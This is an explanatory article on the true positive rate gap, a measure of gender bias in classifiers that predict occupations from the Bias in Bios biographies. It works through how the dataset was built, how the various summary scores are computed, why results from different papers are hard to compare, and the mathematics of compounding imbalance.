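# The true positive rate gap: measuring gender bias in classifiers that predict occupations from biographies

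## Predicting occupations from biographies: the task and the dataset

In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers to predict people's occupations from short online biographies. One classifier correctly identified 71% of the male surgeons in the test data, but only 54.5% of the female surgeons. The true positive rate gap (TPR gap) for an occupation is the percentage of women in it whom a classifier correctly identifies minus the percentage of men. For these surgeons the gap is −16.5 percentage points, which is negative because the classifier correctly identified a smaller share of the women.

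Bias in Bios is also the name of the dataset the group built, which has stayed in use longer than the programs. *Systematic Evaluation of Predictive Fairness* (Han, Shen and colleagues, 2022) lists it among the handful of datasets that researchers have mostly used to test methods for reducing bias, and it still appears in papers from 2026. Most of the published gaps therefore depend on how the group assembled this dataset.

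### One biography in, one occupation out

The classifier takes a biography without its first sentence and must assign it exactly one of 28 occupations, from accountant to yoga teacher. The first sentence is removed because it states the person's occupation. De-Arteaga and colleagues give the example of an invented nurse, Nancy Lee, whose biography opens by naming her profession. The classifier gets only the rest, which says she has a degree from Lehigh University and years of experience in weight loss surgery, patient support, education and diabetes. Some of that might also appear in a dietitian's or surgeon's biography, so mistakes are easy to make.

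The surgeon figures come from a simple classifier. It represents each biography as a "bag of words", the set of words that occur in it regardless of order, and learns from labelled examples how much each word counts for or against each occupation. The group also trained two more elaborate classifiers and found gaps in all three.

Language models can now predict occupations without any training on the biographies. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (Kher, Do and colleagues, 2026) gives 16 openly available models a biography and the list of 28 occupations, and each model has to name one. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) uses an easier task, in which a model chooses between two occupations listed in random order. Random guessing would be right half the time with two occupations but only one time in 28 with the full list, so rates from the two versions are not comparable.

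### Hits and misses

To score a single occupation, evaluators turn it into a yes-or-no question and lump the other 27 together as "no". Take surgeons. A surgeon whom the classifier labels a surgeon is a true positive, and a surgeon whom it labels anything else is a false negative. A physician or a poet whom it labels a surgeon is a false positive. The true positive rate (TPR) is then

TPR = true positives ÷ (true positives + false negatives).

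The denominator of the true positive rate is the number of actual surgeons. To compare genders, evaluators compute the rate separately for women and men. For gender g and occupation y, the rate is P(Ŷ = y | Y = y, G = g), where Y is the person's true occupation, Ŷ is the predicted occupation, and G is the person's gender.

Women make up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data, so 1,000 such surgeons would include 146 women and 854 men. At the rates above, the classifier would correctly identify about 80 of the women and 606 of the men. Its true positive rate for all surgeons together would be about 69%, which is close to the rate for men because most of the surgeons are men. The gap shows only when the rates for women and men are calculated separately.

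The true positive rate does not count false positives. A classifier that labelled half the physicians as surgeons could still have an excellent true positive rate for surgeons. But each person gets only one label, so every mistake is a false positive for one occupation and a false negative for another, and the mislabelled physicians would lower the true positive rate for physicians.

### Why the true positive rate

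The gap is based on a fairness criterion that Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016). They wanted a test for discrimination that needs only the prediction, the true outcome and the person's group, since outsiders often cannot see how a commercial scoring system works.

One well-known test of this kind is demographic parity, which requires that every group receive the favourable decision equally often. Hardt and colleagues objected that a bank could pass by lending to creditworthy people in one group and to the same percentage of unqualified people in the other. They also objected that even a perfect predictor would fail the test if the outcome were more common in one group. The second objection is especially strong for biographies. In Bias in Bios, about 5% of the men and about 1% of the women are surgeons, so a classifier that never made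 a mistake would fail.

"Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning" proposes comparing only people who have the same true outcome. The strict version, equalized odds, requires groups to have equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. The relaxed version, equality of opportunity, requires only equal true positive rates. The paper singles out this rate because in many decisions one outcome is the advantaged one, such as repaying a loan or earning a promotion. People who would repay should have the same chance of getting the loan whatever group they belong to. The relaxed version does not restrict how the bank treats people who would default.

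Another reason is practical, since a weaker condition leaves more room for accurate decisions. In a case study of 301,536 American credit scores, with race as the protected attribute, Hardt and colleagues calculated that a lender would keep 92.8% of the maximum profit under equality of opportunity, 80.2% under equalized odds, and 69.8% under demographic parity.

Occupations do not divide so neatly into one advantaged outcome and the rest. Han and colleagues argue that equality of opportunity still suits tasks with many categories, because each category can be treated in turn as the favourable outcome, with all the others as the alternative. The loan argument applies best when somebody is looking for a surgeon, because being found benefits the surgeon. It applies less well when the classifier labels a nurse as a physician, though this still counts as a miss.

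A poor classifier can also have equal true positive rates. If it called everybody a professor, its rate for both genders would be 100% for professors and zero for the other 27 occupations, so it would satisfy equality of opportunity perfectly. It would be right about 30% of the time, because professors make up about 30% of the dataset. A gap is therefore hard to interpret without the classifier's accuracy. Hardt and colleagues warned against treating the criterion as proof of fairness or unfairness, and meant it as a way of finding cases that need a closer look.

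### Building the dataset

The biographies come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. De-Arteaga and colleagues searched it for lines that begin with two capitalised words, as a name would, then "is a" or "is an", an optional modifier and a job title. The titles came from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' standard list of occupations. The researchers first searched a small part of the archive to find the 28 most common occupations, after merging some titles (for instance, "economics professor" became "professor"). They then extracted biographies in those 28 occupations from sixteen crawls of the web made between 2014 and 2018.

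The opening sentence of each biography supplies the true occupation label, and the classifier receives the text that follows. The pronouns supply the gender label. Such biographies are usually written in the third person by the subject or someone close to them, so "he" or "she" probably reflects how the person identifies, though the authors concede that a binary label leaves some people out.

The same biography often appears on several websites, so the group also removed duplicates. They treated two entries as duplicates if the first name, last name and occupation matched, unless the middle names conflicted. This rule is sensible, but it merges two different professors who share a common name and have no middle name listed. It also keeps two entries, with different labels, for a person described as a surgeon on one website and a professor on another.

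This left 397,340 biographies. Professors are by far the largest group, with 118,400, and rappers are the smallest, with 1,406. The median biography is 72 tokens long (roughly, words and punctuation marks), the shortest is 18 and the longest is 194.

The group used 65% of the biographies for training, 10% for validation (tuning the classifier) and 25% (99,335 biographies) for testing. They stratified the split by occupation, so each part has the same mix of occupations as the whole. They made the test set large because some occupations have so few members of one gender that a smaller sample might contain hardly any.

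Later papers often report slightly different totals. At first, anyone who wanted the data had to rebuild it from the sixteen crawls with the group's code, which Microsoft, its publisher, estimates takes about four days on a 64-core machine. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) recovered 393,423 biographies and explained in *Null It Out* that 5,557 were no longer on the web. LabHC describes its ready-made copy, *Bias in Bios*, as the same reduced version, but its three parts add up to 396,189. These differences are about 1% of the data and can hardly matter for professors, but they could slightly shift results for the rarest combinations of occupation and gender, where a test set holds a few dozen people.

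### Women and men in each occupation

Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi (2019), in *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification*, print the number of women and men in every occupation, but with the two column headings swapped, so their table lists 1,738 female nurses and 17,263 male ones. Other counts confirm the error. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2024), in *Balancing the Scales*, find 17,236 women and 1,735 men among the nurses in their version of the data, and Han and colleagues put the female share of nurses in the training data at 90.8%. With the headings as printed, women would make up 53.9% of the whole dataset, whereas LabHC gives 46.1%. The table below shows five of the occupations from Prost and colleagues with the headings corrected.

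| Occupation | Women | Men | Female share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dietitian | 3,696 | 289 | 92.7% |
| Nurse | 17,263 | 1,738 | 90.9% |
| Professor | 53,438 | 65,049 | 45.1% |
| Surgeon | 2,023 | 11,637 | 14.8% |
| Rapper | 136 | 1,274 | 9.6% |

The dataset as a whole is roughly balanced by gender, but many of its occupations are not. Physicians, journalists and poets are split almost evenly, while software engineers are mostly men, in about the same proportion as surgeons.

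The test set contains a quarter of the data, including about 34 biographies of female rappers. With so few, a single changed prediction moves the classifier's true positive rate for female rappers by about three percentage points. The same change has a negligible effect on the rate for female professors, who have more than 13,000 biographies in the test set.

### Why a recruiter might want this, and what could go wrong

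Some professional networking sites list a person's occupation in its own field. Where it isn't listed, recruiters often go through candidates' websites by hand to find out what they currently do, as De-Arteaga and colleagues note. A classifier could do that reading instead and give the recruiter a list of, for example, surgeons.

Software that reads CVs and biographies is appealing because recruiters have so much text to search. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, studied Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs and view an average of about 106 per vacancy. Since 2023, a recommendation program there has scored how well the text of each CV matches that of a job advertisement, and recruiters see its suggestions before they start their own search. This task is different from picking one of 28 occupations, and more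 useful, but it has a similar weakness. A suitable candidate whose CV gets a low score is not suggested, and the recruiter may never find that CV.

De-Arteaga and colleagues worried about which candidates the classifier would miss. In their results, the true positive rate tended to be lower for women in mostly male occupations and for men in mostly female ones. Women were 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but only 11.6% of the surgeons the classifier recognised. A recruiter who worked from the classifier's list would start with a pool even more male than the profession. If the people hired from that pool then supplied the data for the next classifier, the female share could shrink again.

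The authors connect this with compounding injustice, an idea from political philosophy which holds that people have a moral duty not to harm others through actions that draw on an earlier injustice against them and make it worse. This applies only where an occupation's imbalance comes from past discrimination, and the dataset cannot show whether it does. The authors measured how often their own classifiers failed to identify people's occupations, but they did not examine a recruiting system in use. Linking those errors to lost jobs therefore requires a prediction about what employers would do with such a tool.

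## How the gap is computed and summarised

Computing a TPR gap requires only counting. For each biography in the test set, the evaluator needs the person's true occupation, their gender and the occupation the classifier predicted.

1. Run the classifier on every test biography and write down the one occupation it predicts. Most classifiers produce a score for each of the 28 occupations, and the prediction is the occupation with the highest score.
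2. Sort the biographies by true occupation and gender. With 28 occupations and two genders this makes 56 groups, or "cells".
3. In each cell, divide the number of correct predictions by the number of biographies. The result is the true positive rate for gender g and occupation y: TPR(g, y) = P(prediction = y | gender = g, occupation = y).
4. For each occupation, subtract the men's rate from the women's: Gap(y) = TPR(women, y) − TPR(men, y).
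5. Combine the 28 gaps into one summary score.

Researchers largely agree on how to compute the 28 gaps, but they have combined the gaps in at least half a dozen ways, which can make the same classifier look very different.

### A worked example

Suppose a classifier chooses among three occupations, and the test set contains 1,700 women and 1,700 men. De-Arteaga and colleagues measured the rates for surgeons below, and the other figures are invented.

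| Occupation | Women correct | Men correct | TPR, women | TPR, men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | 109 of 200 | 710 of 1,000 | 0.545 | 0.710 | −0.165 |
| Nurse | 900 of 1,000 | 75 of 100 | 0.900 | 0.750 | +0.150 |
| Professor | 430 of 500 | 510 of 600 | 0.860 | 0.850 | +0.010 |

The negative gap for surgeons means that women are at a disadvantage, and the positive gap for nurses means that men are. Some papers subtract the other way round. *MABEL* (He, Xia and colleagues, 2022), which presents a method for reducing gender bias in language models, subtracts the women's rate from the men's, so a positive gap means that men do better. Papers also switch between fractions and percentage points, so the surgeons' gap may appear as 0.165 or 16.5.

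The gap is a difference, so it does not show how high the two rates are. Rates of 0.800 and 0.965 would give the same gap as the surgeons' 0.545 and 0.710, although the classifier would miss far fewer surgeons of either gender. An evaluator who cares about relative differences can divide the rates instead of subtracting them. The rate for female surgeons is 77% of the rate for male surgeons in the example, and would be 83% with the higher pair of rates.

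### Reducing many gaps to one number

De-Arteaga and colleagues introduced the gap without a summary score. They plotted each occupation's gap against its female share, showing all 28 occupations at once. Plots are awkward for comparing many debiasing methods, and later papers mostly report one or two numbers. The table lists the summaries in use, where n is the number of occupations.

| Summary | How to calculate it | Value in the example |
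|---|---|---|
| Signed mean | add the gaps, divide by n | −0.002 |
| Mean absolute gap | drop the minus signs, add, divide by n | 0.108 |
| RMS gap | square the gaps, add, divide by n, take the square root | 0.129 |
| Maximum gap | take the largest gap, ignoring its sign | 0.165 |
| Sum of absolute gaps | drop the minus signs, add | 0.325 |
| Pooled accuracy difference | accuracy for all women minus accuracy for all men | +0.085 |

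The signed mean is close to zero here because the gap against female surgeons and the gap against male nurses cancel out. Someone who saw only that number would conclude that the classifier treats women and men alike. The signed mean does show whether one gender has a higher true positive rate on average, which none of the next four summaries can show.

Following earlier work by Garg and others on fairness in text classification, Prost and colleagues took the absolute value of each gap before averaging, so that positive and negative gaps would not cancel. The result was 0.108, which means that the true positive rates for women and men in an occupation differ by about 11 percentage points on average. But the same average could come from three gaps of equal size, or from one gap of 0.325 and two of zero.

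The sum of absolute gaps has the same weakness, since it is the mean multiplied by the number of occupations. *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov, 2022) uses it as one of its main scores. The sum also grows with the number of occupations, so comparing sums over different numbers of occupations can mislead. *Choose Your Lenses* (Orgad and Belinkov, 2022) reports a sum of 2.35 for a classifier built on the language model RoBERTa. That is much larger than the example's 0.325, but the mean over its 28 occupations is 0.084, which is less than the example's 0.108.

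The RMS gap comes from Romanov, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2019), in *What's in a Name?*, a follow-up to *Bias in Bios* by largely the same team. They were testing ways to reduce bias and wanted a single score for comparing them. They chose the root mean square over a plain average because it gives larger gaps more influence, and they cared more about reducing larger biases. As a formula,

RMS gap = √( (Gap(1)² + Gap(2)² + … + Gap(n)²) ÷ n ).

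In the example, the squared gaps are 0.0272, 0.0225 and 0.0001. Their mean is 0.0166, so the RMS is 0.129. The professors' gap adds almost nothing to this score. Three equal gaps of 0.108 would have an RMS of 0.108, while one gap of 0.325 and two of zero would have an RMS of 0.188, even though the mean absolute gap is the same in both cases.

Because the RMS gives extra weight to large gaps, one or two occupations can dominate the score. In Romanov and colleagues' results for an ordinary classifier, with names and pronouns left in the text, the RMS gap was 0.173 and the largest single gap was 0.511. One occupation out of 28 therefore accounted for about 31% of the sum of the squared gaps. If that occupation has few members of one gender, much of the score depends on a handful of people, and part of it may be due to chance.

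Romanov and colleagues also introduced the maximum gap, for worst-case analysis. In the example, it is 0.165, the gap for surgeons. The maximum stays the same when the gaps for other occupations shrink or grow, unless one of them becomes the largest, so a method could remove the nurses' gap entirely and its maximum would still be 0.165.

Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2023), in *Fair Enough*, describe the mean absolute gap, the RMS gap and the maximum with the generalised mean, which raises each absolute gap to a power p, averages the results, and raises the average to the power 1/p. With p = 1 this is the mean absolute gap, with p = 2 it is the RMS gap, and as p grows without limit it approaches the maximum. The score never falls as p rises, which is why the example gives 0.108, 0.129 and 0.165 in that order. Choosing among the three summaries therefore means deciding how much more a large gap should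 count than several small ones, which is a judgement about harm.

These scores discard the direction of the gaps, whatever power is used. If the nurses' gap were −0.150 instead of +0.150, the classifier would recognise women less often than men in two of the three occupations, but the mean absolute gap, RMS gap, maximum and sum would not change.

### Pooling everyone together

The pooled accuracy difference is calculated without separating occupations. In the example, the classifier correctly predicts the occupations of 1,439 of the 1,700 women (84.6%) and 1,295 of the 1,700 men (76.2%), a difference of 8.5 percentage points in favour of women. Yet female surgeons have the lowest true positive rate of the six combinations of gender and occupation.

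This happens because women and men work in different occupations, and the classifier recognises some occupations more reliably than others. Most of the women in the example are nurses, whom it usually recognises, and most of the men are surgeons, whom it often misses. A second classifier that recognised 70% of surgeons, 90% of nurses and 85% of professors, with identical rates for women and men, would have a TPR gap of zero in every occupation. Its pooled difference would still be +0.097, larger than the first classifier's. The pooled difference therefore does not show whether women and men in the same occupation have the same chance of being recognised.

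The pooled difference is nevertheless sometimes called the gap. He and colleagues have a column headed "TPR GAP", which they describe as the difference in true positive rate between men's and women's biographies. For BERT, a language model that many of these papers start from, accuracy is 84.69% for men and 83.50% for women, and the column gives 1.189. This is the pooled difference, because the true positive rate over all occupations together equals the accuracy when each person has exactly one true occupation. The next column gives an RMS gap of 0.144 for the same model, which is 14.4 percentage points, compared with 1.2 for the pooled difference.

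Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bi-directional Bias Attribution*, took both measures from He and colleagues and applied them to newer language models. For Llama-3.1, an openly available model from Meta, they report a "Gap-TPR" of 6.05 and an "RMS-TPR" of 28.50. The model's accuracy is 7.23 points higher for women than for men, so the 6.05 must come from something other than subtracting one accuracy from the other. The calculation they used is unclear from the written definition.

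The two scores can also move in opposite directions. When Lin and colleagues tried a debiasing method that changes the prompt on the related model Llama-3.2, the Gap-TPR fell from 4.50 to 1.20, but the RMS-TPR rose from 25.61 to 29.08. Overall accuracy dropped from 71% to 55%. Reporting only the Gap-TPR would have made the method look like a clear success and misled readers about its effect on individual occupations.

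### The gap-share correlation

To summarise how closely the gaps in their plots followed the gender balance of the occupations, De-Arteaga and colleagues used the correlation between an occupation's gap and its female share, a number between −1 and +1. Writing d for an occupation's gap, s for its female share, and d̄ and s̄ for their averages over all occupations, the formula is

r = Σ(s − s̄)(d − d̄) ÷ √( Σ(s − s̄)² × Σ(d − d̄)² ).

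In the example, the female shares are 16.7% for surgeons, 90.9% for nurses and 45.5% for professors. The gaps are −0.165, +0.150 and +0.010 respectively, so the correlation between female share and gap is 0.98. The three points lie almost on a straight line, with surgeons at the bottom and nurses at the top.

The correlation measures only how regular that pattern is. If every gap were a tenth as large, the RMS gap would drop from 0.129 to 0.013 and the correlation would still be 0.98. For this reason, Orgad and colleagues report the correlation alongside the sum of absolute gaps.

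Adding the same amount to every gap also leaves the correlation unchanged. Suppose the classifier recognised men 20 percentage points less often in all three occupations. The gaps would become +0.035, +0.350 and +0.210, and the correlation would still be 0.98, but women would have the higher rate in every occupation, including surgeons. A high correlation is therefore not enough to establish that the minority gender in each occupation has the lower rate, and one has to check the signs of the gaps too.

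If a classifier has no gaps, the correlation is undefined, because the formula divides zero by zero. If the gaps are very small but nonzero, the correlation can take almost any value, depending on small chance variations in the data. This makes it an awkward target for debiasing methods, because it becomes less meaningful as they shrink the gaps.

The direction of subtraction changes the sign of the correlation but not the RMS gap, because squaring removes the sign. Taking men minus women and correlating the result with the female share would turn 0.98 into −0.98. *Null It Out*, the 2020 paper that named the measure "TPR-GAP" and adopted the RMS from Romanov and colleagues, gives its RMS gap for men and its correlation for women. The two are consistent, but a reader who correlated the men's gaps with the women's shares would reverse the sign of the correlation.

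Evaluators also have to choose a source for the female shares. Orgad and colleagues computed them from the training data before any rebalancing. For a different language task they took the shares from US labour statistics, and one could do the same for biographies. Shares from the training data measure what the classifier learned from, while those from labour statistics measure the workforce. The shares cannot come from a test set balanced to contain equal numbers of women and men in each occupation, because every share would be 50% and the correlation would again be undefined.

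### The calculation in code, and what to report with it

The whole procedure fits in a few lines of pseudocode:

```
for each occupation y:
    for each gender g in {women, men}:
        cell = test biographies with occupation y and gender g
        if cell is empty:
            leave y out and report it
        TPR[g, y] = correct predictions in cell / size of cell
    gap[y] = TPR[women, y] - TPR[men, y]

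n         = number of occupations with a gap
mean_abs  = sum of |gap[y]| / n
rms       = square root of (sum of gap[y]^2 / n)
maximum   = largest |gap[y]|
corr      = correlation of gap[y] with female_share[y]
```

Several choices outside these lines can each change the result, including how the test set is selected. Prost and colleagues assigned each biography to the test set at random with a 15% probability, which leaves about 20 female rappers to test on, compared with 34 in De-Arteaga and colleagues' split. Lin and colleagues used a reduced version of the dataset.

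The balance of women and men in the test set had little effect on the gap when Orgad and Belinkov tested the same classifier on the original test set and on two balanced versions. They made one version by repeating biographies of the rarer gender in each occupation, and the other by dropping some biographies of the more common gender. The sum of absolute gaps rose from 2.35 to 2.41 and 2.38 respectively, and the correlation fell from 0.78 to 0.75 in both. This is expected because a true positive rate is a share within one cell (one gender in one occupation), so adding or removing people at random should not shift it systematically, though rates from small cells are noisier. Measures that mix the cells, such as the pooled accuracy difference, can shift systematically when the balance changes.

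Papers must also state whether the classifier's input included names and pronouns. In Romanov and colleagues' results, removing such words ("scrubbing") reduced the RMS gap from 0.173 to 0.111 without any debiasing method. Papers differ in which words they scrub. De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted the person's first name and eleven words, such as "she", "his" and "mrs". Orgad and colleagues also deleted words such as "husband" and "wife", and Prost and colleagues added a longer list of gendered pairs.

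The usual summaries give each occupation equal weight, so rappers count as much as professors, although the dataset has 84 times as many professors. This suits a researcher who wants small occupations to matter. Someone interested in how many people the errors affect might weight occupations by size instead. In the example, that would raise the mean absolute gap only slightly, from 0.108 to 0.110, but it could change the mean a lot in the real dataset.

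Evaluators need a rule for occupations in which one gender has no test biographies. If a small test sample contains no female rappers, their true positive rate is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. A program that records it as zero will create a false gap as large as the rate for male rappers, and the RMS will magnify it. Leaving the occupation out is safer, but then the score covers 27 occupations, and the paper should name the missing one. When a language model answers in free text, the evaluator must also decide how to treat answers that are not on the list. Kher and colleagues avoided this problem by restricting each model's output to the 28 names.

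Training usually involves randomness, so the same method produces a slightly different classifier each time. He and colleagues averaged three runs, Romanov and colleagues four, and Orgad and colleagues ten. *Balancing out Bias* (2021) gives the mean and standard deviation over five, which shows how far the runs differed. The order of averaging also matters. If an occupation's gap is +0.05 in one run and −0.05 in another, averaging the gaps first gives zero, but calculating a score for each run and then averaging the scores gives 0.05.

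*Fair Enough*, by Han and colleagues, includes a checklist for such reports. Researchers should give the size of each part of the dataset, the number of people in each combination of class and group, the metric, and whether the comparison uses raw scores, differences or ratios. They should also state how they combined the groups within a class and then the classes, with a reason for each choice.

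### Why scores from different papers are hard to compare

Some papers summarise the gaps in other ways, which would give the three-occupation classifier different numbers from those in the table. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* averages the squared gaps without taking the square root, so the classifier's result would be 0.017 instead of 0.129. *Towards Equal Opportunity Fairness through Adversarial Learning* (2022) also reports fairness as one minus the RMS gap, so higher is better and the classifier would score 0.871.

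That paper also computes the gap for each occupation differently, by adding together each group's distance from the overall true positive rate. With two genders, this sum equals the difference between their rates. In the surgeon example, the overall rate is 0.6825; women are 0.1375 below it and men 0.0275 above it, which adds up to the same gap of 0.165. A paper that averaged the two distances would report half as much. With more than two groups, the sum is no longer simply the difference between two rates.

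Kher and colleagues instead use "gap" to mean the total variation distance between the predictions for women and for men. This is half the sum, over occupations, of the absolute difference between the share of women and the share of men whom the model assigns to each occupation. The calculation does not use true occupations. In the three-occupation example, a perfect classifier would have a TPR gap of zero for every occupation but a total variation distance of 0.53, because the women and men in the example are distributed differently across the occupations.

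Papers that use the same formula on the same dataset can report different gaps before any debiasing. *Null It Out* reports an RMS gap of 0.184 for BERT, and He and colleagues report 0.144. *Null It Out* trained only a simple classifier on the output of an unmodified BERT, whereas He and colleagues trained BERT itself on the biographies, which probably explains part of the difference. The 0.040 difference between these baselines is larger than the improvement that many debiasing methods achieve.

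Copying results from one paper's table into another's also makes methods harder to compare. *Null It Out* introduced a debiasing method called INLP and reported an RMS gap of 0.095 at 75.2% accuracy with BERT. A paper by He and colleagues lists INLP at 0.067 and 70.5%, figures taken from a 2022 paper by Ravfogel and others. Both pairs may well be correct for their own set-ups, but a new method with a gap of 0.080 would look better than INLP if compared with the first result and worse if compared with the second.

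Most debiasing methods also have a setting that trades accuracy for smaller gaps, and researchers must pick one version to report. Han and colleagues compared four methods on a variant of Bias in Bios that adds economic status to gender. They chose which version to report using seven rules, such as the highest accuracy, the smallest gap, or the smallest gap among versions that lose no more than five points of accuracy. They then scored each chosen version on accuracy and fairness together. Each method scored best under at least one rule.

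Comparisons within a single paper are more reliable, if one team ran all the methods with the same data, text and settings. He and colleagues reran three earlier methods for this reason, and called for common evaluation settings across the field. An easier remedy would be to publish the counts. For each of the 56 cells, a paper would give the number of people and the number the classifier classified correctly. Any reader could then work out every TPR summary described here from those 112 numbers.

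## What a gap implies mathematically

The main mathematical results about the TPR gap concern one occupation at a time, and De-Arteaga and colleagues proved two of them. First, if a classifier has a lower true positive rate for an occupation's minority gender, that gender makes up an even smaller share of the people it correctly assigns to the occupation than of the occupation itself. Second, if the biographies within an occupation contain no information about gender, the gap must be zero.

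### How a gap changes the share of women

Let s be the female share of an occupation. The women whom the classifier recognises make up s × TPR(women) of all its members, and the men whom it recognises make up (1 − s) × TPR(men). By Bayes' rule, the female share among correctly recognised members, s′, is the women's part of that total:

s′ = s × TPR(women) ÷ [s × TPR(women) + (1 − s) × TPR(men)].

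Dividing the women's part by the men's part gives the odds that a correctly recognised member is a woman:

s′ ÷ (1 − s′) = [s ÷ (1 − s)] × [TPR(women) ÷ TPR(men)].

The new odds are the original odds multiplied by the ratio of the two rates. A negative gap means this ratio is below one, so the odds fall and so does the female share, which proves the theorem.

For surgeons in the test data, the original odds are 0.146 ÷ 0.854, or 0.171, which is about one woman for every six men. The ratio of the true positive rates is 0.545 ÷ 0.710, or 0.768. Multiplying the two gives odds of 0.131, and converting those to a share gives 11.6%, the figure in the paper.

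De-Arteaga and colleagues state the theorem for a gender that makes up less than half of the occupation, but the proof never uses that condition. If women were 90% of an occupation and the classifier had the same two rates, their share would fall to 87.4%, making the occupation look more balanced than it is. The condition only ensures that the change in share worsens an existing imbalance, which is what De-Arteaga and colleagues mean by compounding.

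The same result can be written as a change in the share:

s′ − s = s × (1 − s) × gap ÷ TPR(all),

where TPR(all) is the rate for women and men together. For surgeons this is 0.146 × 0.854 × (−0.165) ÷ 0.686, or −3.0 percentage points. The change always has the same sign as the gap. It is larger in balanced occupations, because s × (1 − s) is largest when s is one half. With the surgeons' rates, an evenly split occupation would go from 50% women to 43.4%.

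The theorem covers only true positives, but a recruiter searching for surgeons also gets the classifier's false positives. Suppose the classifier recognises 686 of 1,000 surgeons and also labels 100 physicians as surgeons, half of them women. Women would then make up 16.5% of the list, more than their share of the profession, but still only 11.6% of the real surgeons on it.

### Equal gaps can have unequal effects

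The gap is a difference between two rates, but compounding depends on their ratio. The table applies several pairs of rates to an occupation that starts with 14.6% women. All the pairs except the surgeons' are invented.

| TPR, women | TPR, men | Gap | Ratio | Female share of true positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.90 | −0.20 | 0.78 | 11.7% |
| 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.75 | 11.4% |
| 0.10 | 0.30 | −0.20 | 0.33 | 5.4% |
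| 0.545 | 0.71 | −0.165 | 0.77 | 11.6% |
| 0.40 | 0.55 | −0.15 | 0.73 | 11.1% |

The first three pairs have the same gap, but the third reduces the women's share far more. A debiasing method that changed the surgeons' rates from 0.545 and 0.71 to 0.40 and 0.55 (the last two rows) would reduce the gap, and a paper would report this as an improvement. But it would also reduce women's share of the recognised surgeons, and the classifier would miss more surgeons of both genders.

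The ratio can also hide a large difference in miss rates. With true positive rates of 0.95 for women and 0.99 for men, the female share would fall only from 14.6% to 14.1%, but the classifier would miss women five times as often as men. An evaluator who cares about the people left out should also compare the miss rates.

### Repeating the selection

If the true positives of each round become the candidates for the next and the rates stay constant, the odds after n rounds are the original odds multiplied by the ratio to the power n. The female share of surgeons would fall from 14.6% to 11.6% after one round, 9.2% after two, 7.2% after three and 1.2% after ten.

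This calculation needs new biographies in every round. A classifier that reads the same biographies a second time will normally give the same answers, so it would recognise everyone who passed the first round and the share would stay at 11.6%. The candidate pool also has to be refilled, because ten rounds at these rates would otherwise reduce 1,000 surgeons to about 28.

De-Arteaga and colleagues simulated ten rounds in which the rates varied. They used the most elaborate of their three classifiers, a recurrent neural network, which reads the words of a biography in order. They fitted a straight line to its gaps to predict an occupation's gap from its female share. In each round they read the gap off the line, calculated the share of women among the true positives, and used that share to find the next gap. They repeated this for several starting shares. Because different pairs of rates can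 produce the same gap, they tried different pairs for each gap and showed the results as bands.

The formula they print for updating the share contains an error. In the notation used here, it is

s(next) = s × TPR(women) ÷ [(1 − s) × (TPR(women) + gap) + s × TPR(women)].

The term in round brackets, TPR(women) + gap, should equal the men's rate. The paper defines the gap as the women's rate minus the men's, so the plus sign should be a minus. For surgeons, the printed formula would use a men's rate of 0.380 instead of 0.710, and the female share would rise to 19.7%. The error is probably only in the printed formula, because the paper reports that the imbalances grew in its simulation, as they would with the correct sign.

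The share of women falls faster if the gap depends on that share. Suppose the line gives a gap of zero at 50% women and −0.08 at 30%, and the men's rate stays at 0.80. An occupation that starts with 30% women would have 7.5% after ten rounds. If the women's rate stayed at its starting value of 0.72, the share would be 13.0%. Each fall in the share widens the gap, which makes the next fall larger than it would be with a constant gap. Above 50% women, the same process would reduce the share of men.

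"Bias in Bios" compares this to the "leaky pipeline", the gradual loss of an underrepresented group over successive stages of a career. The simulation is much simpler than a career. It uses a line drawn from different occupations at one time to predict how the gap in a single occupation would change over time. The classifier is not retrained on each new pool, and the simulation leaves out people who enter the occupation without the classifier's help, who could slow or stop the decline. The simulation shows what the theorem implies if a classifier controls every round, not how fast a real profession would change.

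### When the gap must be zero

The second result concerns the text. Suppose that, among surgeons, every possible biography is exactly as likely to belong to a given woman as to a given man. Writing X for the text the classifier reads, this means

P(X = x | woman, surgeon) = P(X = x | man, surgeon) for every text x.

For a classifier that reads only the text, the true positive rate for women is the total probability, among female surgeons, of all the biographies it labels "surgeon". The rate for men is the total probability of those same biographies among male surgeons. If each biography is equally probable among female and male surgeons, the two totals are equal and the gap is zero. This holds for any such classifier, even a badly trained one. Hardt and colleagues show more generally that if a score is independent of the group given the true outcome, so is any prediction derived only from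 that score.

Researchers mostly use the result in reverse. If the gap is larger than chance in the test sample would produce, the text must carry some information about gender within the occupation, even with names and pronouns removed. De-Arteaga and colleagues also trained classifiers that guessed gender from scrubbed biographies better than chance.

If the scrubbed biographies in an occupation carried no information about gender, reading them could not improve on a guess based on the occupation's female share. The paper says the two genders would then be equally probable for any scrubbed biography, but that is true only if the occupation has as many women as men, as in the balanced sample used for the paper's test. Among surgeons, always guessing "man" would be right 85.4% of the time without reading anything.

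A gap does not show what the information is. De-Arteaga and colleagues mention that women and men might describe the same work differently or specialise in different parts of an occupation. If a larger share of female surgeons than of male surgeons worked in a specialty that the classifier confuses with another occupation, there would be a gap even if the classifier treated everyone in that specialty alike.

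### Why a zero gap does not show that gender was ignored

The converse of the theorem is false. Suppose 80% of female surgeons and 40% of male surgeons mention teaching, and a classifier recognises 70% of surgeons whether they mention it or not. The gap is zero, although the text contains a strong clue to gender.

A classifier can also have a zero gap because it uses gender. Hardt and colleagues propose a method that can do this by setting a different threshold for each group. If 70% of female surgeons get a "surgeon" score above 0.4 and 70% of male surgeons get one above 0.5, using those scores as the thresholds gives both groups a true positive rate of 70%. But when a woman and a man both score 0.45, the classifier labels the woman a surgeon and not the man, only because of their gender.

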